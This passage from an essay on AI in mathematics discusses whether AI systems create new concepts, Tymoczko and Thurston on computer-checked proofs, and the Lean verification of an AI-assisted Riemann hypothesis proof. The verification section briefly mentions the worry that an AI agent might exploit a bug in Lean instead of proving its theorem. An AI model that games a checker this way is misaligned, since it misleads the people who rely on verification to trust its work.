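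Pharos's first attempt produced no improvement. Given Bosch's paper and the new lower bound, it then reduced his upper bound to an exponential in about an hour. Bosch suggested that the two problems might belong to a common framework and prompted Pharos with this idea. Between half an hour and an hour later, it had written a manuscript that treats both as cases of a single definition, in the language of Hamiltonian mechanics, a standard way of writing the laws of motion. The agent came up with the definition, and a person named it "collision systems". Pharos then raised the lower bound on the base of the exponential from about 1.26 to 1.32, for a relaxed version of the problem, and reduced the upper bound from 8 to 3.98. The two mathematicians spent several days simplifying the proof. They say that Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, had failed to find a common framework.

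This is awkward for a strict reading of Gangloff. He discusses the objection that the right prompt might already draw out the missing ability, and replies that prompting only combines what the model already has. Here a prompt asked for a unifying definition, and the system produced one good enough to support better bounds. But a person noticed that the two problems belonged together, which is the step Gangloff cares about most. Hamiltonian mechanics is also nearly two centuries old. The case is small, and the account comes from the system's users and from Liu, who works on this family of systems.

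In another case from Liu, by contrast, the system found the first result and the mathematicians developed it. The case concerns two conjectures about a polynomial attached to every matroid. The stronger is that all the polynomial's zeros are real numbers. The weaker is that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. Liu and a co-author asked Rethlas, the earlier system with one writer and one referee, only about the stronger conjecture, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours. Liu and the co-author then turned the construction into a general method, gave it a geometric meaning, and used it to find a polynomial whose coefficients rise, fall and rise again, which refutes both conjectures.

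Liu takes this as a sign that understanding still needs human experts, and it may be. But the prompt asked Rethlas to prove or disprove one statement, which it did, while Pharos was asked for a framework and produced one. The two cases used different systems and models, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that what a system produces depends heavily on what it is asked for.

### How long a concept takes to prove itself

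Gangloff proposes a rough way to tell a new concept from a new witness. A counterexample tends to be long and tied to the problem it came from, while a concept tends to be short and makes other results provable. He grants that this works only in hindsight. The French Academy, for example, rejected Galois's memoir in 1831 because its referee could not follow the argument. Galois died the next year at twenty, and Joseph Liouville published the work only in 1846. The value of entropy became clear sooner. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai brought it into the theory of random processes in 1958 and 1959, Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that it completely classifies an important family of them, and Lewis Bowen extended it in 2010 to processes built on sofic groups.

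Language models began to settle open problems in significant numbers only in late 2025. If a concept usually needs ten years to show its worth, nobody could have confirmed one from an AI system by December 2026, even if such systems can create them. None has been seen yet, but this is weak evidence that AI systems cannot create them. For the same reason, it is too early to call collision systems or the chain of theta lifts an important new concept. The case for collision systems would be much stronger if somebody found a third problem that fits the definition, and the case for the chain would be much stronger if it settled a question unrelated to zeta functions.

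Judging whether a new concept is useful may take less time than it did with Galois's work. Several proving systems could attempt the same set of open problems, half of them with a new definition in their library and half without it. If the definition is useful, the systems that have it should solve more problems or find shorter proofs. This test would take weeks instead of decades, but it would measure usefulness to machines, which may differ from what helps a person think.

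### What would change the verdict

Gangloff says his view would be refuted by a system that proposed a new category of object whose consequences later vindicated it. The system would also have to choose what to define without a person pointing to it, because otherwise the Pharos case would already count. Zahavy's claim would fail if a model trained on text alone stated a physical principle that nobody had given it and experiments then confirmed it. A model with a pre-1907 training cutoff would be nearly as strong a counterexample if it arrived at the equivalence of gravity and acceleration without being given Einstein's lift thought experiment, provided no later text had leaked into its training data.

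The opposite view, that systems lack new concepts mainly because nobody asks for them, could also be shown wrong. Suppose people asked for unifying definitions in a few hundred areas of mathematics, fixing the requests in advance and publishing every answer. If the answers were mostly old definitions under new names, or definitions that nobody used again, while the same systems kept proving harder theorems, then a lack of requests would not be the main problem. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians later found a short, fruitful concept in one of those areas, using material that the systems also had.

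Levine and colleagues imagine testing talkie on later discoveries, including Turing's 1936 paper. This would test Gangloff's premise on his own example. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 would get Hilbert and Ackermann's question, with no hint that it should define a machine. So far, talkie can write only one-line programs and make small changes to programs it has been shown, so the test needs a much better model with a 1930 cutoff than anyone has built.

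## Whether a proof that nobody understands is knowledge

A computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians first had to decide how to regard such a proof in 1976, when two of them used a computer to help prove the four colour theorem.

### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries never match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*, nobody noticed for about ten years that it was wrong.

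Kempe's strategy was sound. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, shrink that country to a point. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a colour for the missing country, so the original map didn't need five colours.

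Finishing the proof requires a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them, and a similar argument for each one. Kempe thought four cases would do. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed more than a thousand, and their computer took over 1,000 hours to work through them, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check the proof without a computer. Appel recalled that at an early talk, people over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, while people under forty couldn't believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

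### Is it an experiment?

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct an argument that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made in 1979. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, formalizable and surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check it. Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem is not surveyable, because checking the computer's calculations by hand would take more than a lifetime. Mathematicians believe the calculations because they trust the machine, and they trust it because of facts about its hardware and software, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first that people knew partly from experience, and that mathematics was now open to the kind of error that experiments have.

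Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument doesn't become a different kind of argument when a reader can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computer calculations rest partly on experience, but said that human calculations do too. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper relies on eyesight and memory. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know a computer-proved theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

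The history of the four color theorem supports Prawitz. People accepted Kempe's flawed hand proof for a decade. Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found an error in Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof in the 1980s, but they showed that it didn't affect the result. Gonthier later checked the theorem with a proof assistant.

Mathematicians also take long human proofs on trust. The geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) learning as a graduate student that mathematicians quote results without necessarily reading the proofs, and that experts knew some published theorems to be false. He thought that mathematical knowledge was held mainly by a community of people, with the documents as support. So Tymoczko was right that believing the four colour theorem requires trusting something other than one's own reasoning,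 but this was already true of most theorems that most mathematicians use.

### What Lean guarantees about the Riemann proof

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem in the file follows from the axioms, unless the proof exploits a bug in the checking software or the computer makes an error. Many people repeated the check of the Riemann proof to reduce those doubts. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled and that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. A separately written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving its theorem, but Breitner has never seen one do so without being asked.

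A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 97 years to read the original 17 million lines, and 158 days to read the 76,000-line version that Anthropic's researchers posted five days later. These figures are too low, because one line of Lean can call a program that carries out thousands of steps, and both versions rely on Mathlib. Even so, the shorter version came much closer to Tymoczko's standard, though shortening the proof did not by itself explain why the theorem is true.

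The philosopher O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes being able to check each step of a proof from being able to grasp why the steps are enough. Tymoczko had treated them as one. For the four colour theorem, people can grasp the proof's strategy but can't check all the cases. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean checks the steps, but people have little more than an outline of the strategy.

Lean also doesn't check any written argument that comes with the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. In that case, passing Lean's check is no evidence that the written argument works.

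A Lean proof may also assume earlier results without proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof that assumes two older theorems. The researchers compared the statements of both theorems with the published sources by hand, but Lean did not check the theorems' proofs. The Riemann proof assumes no such theorems.

A proof that people can read may still be wrong, and careful reading can take a long time to show it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models to look for mistakes had told Vakil of several problems.

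### Using a theorem without understanding it

If knowledge is a true belief held for a good reason, as the traditional account has it, then anyone who has followed these checks knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Their reasons are at least as good as those behind most theorems that mathematicians quote, but very few people, if any, can fully explain why it is true.

Knowing only that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true is already useful, for example in testing whether a large number n is prime. The Miller–Rabin test tries randomly chosen numbers, but in 1976 Gary Miller proved that, if the hypothesis holds, trying every number up to a modest limit gives a certain answer. Eric Bach later set that limit at 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 for a hundred-digit n. Since the hypothesis was proved in November, passing all these trials proves that n is prime. Other methods could already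 prove that such numbers are prime, so the practical gain is small, but nobody needs to understand the proof of the hypothesis to benefit from it.

### Thurston on understanding

Thurston thought the dispute over the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with whether the proof was correct. He compared this with beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and find that they didn't want the list after all. He judged mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

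He had learned this from experience. Early in his career he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some told him he was killing it. He thought they left because his papers were hard to read and gave answers when people wanted to understand the subject for themselves, not because the interesting questions had run out. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent his lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

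*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that Thurston's essay, as people often forget, was a response to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. Thurston never fully published his proof from that work, and he was defending understanding that lacked a complete written record. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn insisted on a reliable record. The Riemann hypothesis now has a more reliable record than either side could have expected, but people hardly understand the proof.

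### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao divides work on a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in its most natural form. He says finding a proof was the only stage mathematicians stated as a goal. The other stages usually followed, because the person who solved a hard problem normally understood the solution and wanted to explain it. AI systems can find and verify proofs without anyone doing the remaining stages.

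| Stage | Unit distance disproof, May 2026 | Riemann proof, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | an OpenAI model, in one attempt | Alpöge and Claude |
| Verifying it | nine mathematicians; Lean, given two older theorems | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Explaining it | a complete proof of about four pages | an outline |
| Acceptance and use | others have strengthened the result | people accept the theorem but have barely begun to use the method |
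| Textbooks | not yet | not yet |

Tao expects proofs to pile up before each of the later stages. The Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them. He also warns against explanations that are too smooth. In a human paper, an apology or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. AI-written proofs tend to make hard and easy steps look alike.

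Tao proposes that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof that no person can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This is a reasonable rule for journals, but it would be wrong if "incomplete" meant that the theorem was still in doubt. A computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish that the hypothesis is true even if nobody could explain the proof.

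On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) also wrote that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Thurston's experience with foliations makes this plausible and shows that a person's solutions can have the same effect.

### Technical debt and the theorem economy

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) borrows the term "technical debt" from programmers, who use it for the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later. He says that AI proofs often contain unnecessary complications and elaborate calculations with no explanation of their purpose. The proofs may be correct and include important new ideas, but somebody has to extract those ideas. This work is slow and unpleasant, and mathematicians give less credit for it than for the original discovery.

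Cohn thinks an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which is about how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. Cohn says that even if Mochizuki is right, his work has had little influence because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it. But they also don't agree that his proof is correct, so they can't rely on the theorem either. A Lean proof would settle whether it is correct, so the example is less like the Riemann proof than it first appears.

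In Cohn's other, happier example, he spent years on a sphere-packing problem before Maryna Viazovska solved it. Her proof opened new lines of research for him and others, so he counts it as a gain for everyone, including himself.

David Bessis (2026), who left academic mathematics to start a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that theorems were never the most valuable product of mathematics. He says that one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, and that the hard part was sensing that something like it should exist. One of those definitions later helped him solve a classical problem, which made his reputation. He calls the self who solved the problem "a social parasite" on his earlier self, the better mathematician who wrote the definitions. He says the profession rewards theorems but gives no credit for definitions.

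If he is right, AI systems that prove many theorems could ruin the reward system and leave much of the real work undone. But his own case also shows why theorems matter, since solving a classical problem was strong evidence that the definition was good.

### The case for knowing more

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, disagrees with colleagues who want to ban AI from research or reserve certain problems for people. He asks what we would think of cancer researchers who turned down a quick cure because they valued running experiments. In his view, the purpose of mathematics is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether a person or a machine makes the discovery. He compares his opponents to a coachman who objects to cars because the point of travel is the scenery. He doubts that solving big problems will leave fields without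 direction, since most solutions raise deeper questions.

Juhász argues persuasively against a ban. But a cure helps patients who don't understand it, whereas most pure mathematics reaches the public only through people who understand it. The primality test is an exception. Juhász seems to accept this, because he defends AI proofs that people can read and check, and says that others can then study and generalise the methods. He wrote a month before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, which people can't yet use in that way. Thurston and Juhász both want more understanding, so the dispute is mainly about whether people will work out an explanation once a machine has supplied the answer.

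### What later explanations added

Within days of the model's proof, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) shortened and generalised it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They also found a step that was harder than it needed to be.

The construction needs many numbers of size exactly 1 in each number field of an infinite tower, because each one gives a step of length 1. Prime numbers that split into many factors in every field provide them. With t such primes, each used up to the power k, a field contains at least

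((k + 1)^t / r²)^f

of these numbers. Here f measures the size of the field, and r limits how thinly the numbers are spread. The construction works if (k + 1)^t is large enough compared with r. The model kept k at 1 and used many primes. This took careful balancing, since making room for more primes also increases r. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, read the proof and realised that a single prime is enough if k is very large. Their example uses the prime 101, with r = 510,510 and k around 7.6 × 10^17.

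This simpler argument gives n^(1+δ) unit distances, with δ only about 6 × 10^−38. Ignoring constant factors, n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before the extra factor, n^δ, reached two. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin then found a much better construction, with δ = 0.014114. With that δ, the extra factor reaches two when n is about 2 × 10^21.

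The nine mathematicians also traced the ideas to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar trick with primes, and coding theorists had used such towers to build codes. People had already counted numbers of size 1 in a single fixed field. They say the new step was letting the field grow. Other mathematicians can therefore use their paper to see which step to try elsewhere, as well as to check the proof more easily.

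Explanation can also turn a pattern into a theorem. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Geordie Williamson (2026) describes a network whose points are all the orderings of n objects, with a line between two orderings if swapping two objects turns one into the other. He and his colleagues wanted to find the largest hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) inside it. Overnight, AlphaEvolve produced a program that found large ones for n from 10 to 50. The researchers didn't know why it worked, and spent several days translating it into terms people could understand. They then proved that the method works for every n and that, up to a constant factor, no hypercube can be larger. Ellenberg, also on this team, had done something similar when he noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's program.

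These successes started from a short program or a proof that experts could read. Some computer proofs have gone unexplained for much longer. Four mathematicians simplified the four colour proof in the 1990s, but it still needs a computer fifty years after Appel and Haken's work. Williamson also mentions a 2016 proof that takes up 200 terabytes. It shows that any colouring of the whole numbers in red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with a² + b² = c². A colouring that avoids this exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, and the proof gives no reason for this that a person could grasp.

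The Riemann proof may be easier to simplify. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put it at 60,000, adding that most of the argument was probably unnecessary. The much shorter Lean version supports him, though being shorter does not make it an explanation of the proof.

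A proof written with heavy use of AI can still be readable. On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. A proof that a frictionless fluid can break down in finite time without any outside force came first, and the Riemann proof came last. Alpöge and two coauthors wrote the fluid proof with a great deal of AI help, both in Lean and in a form that people can read.
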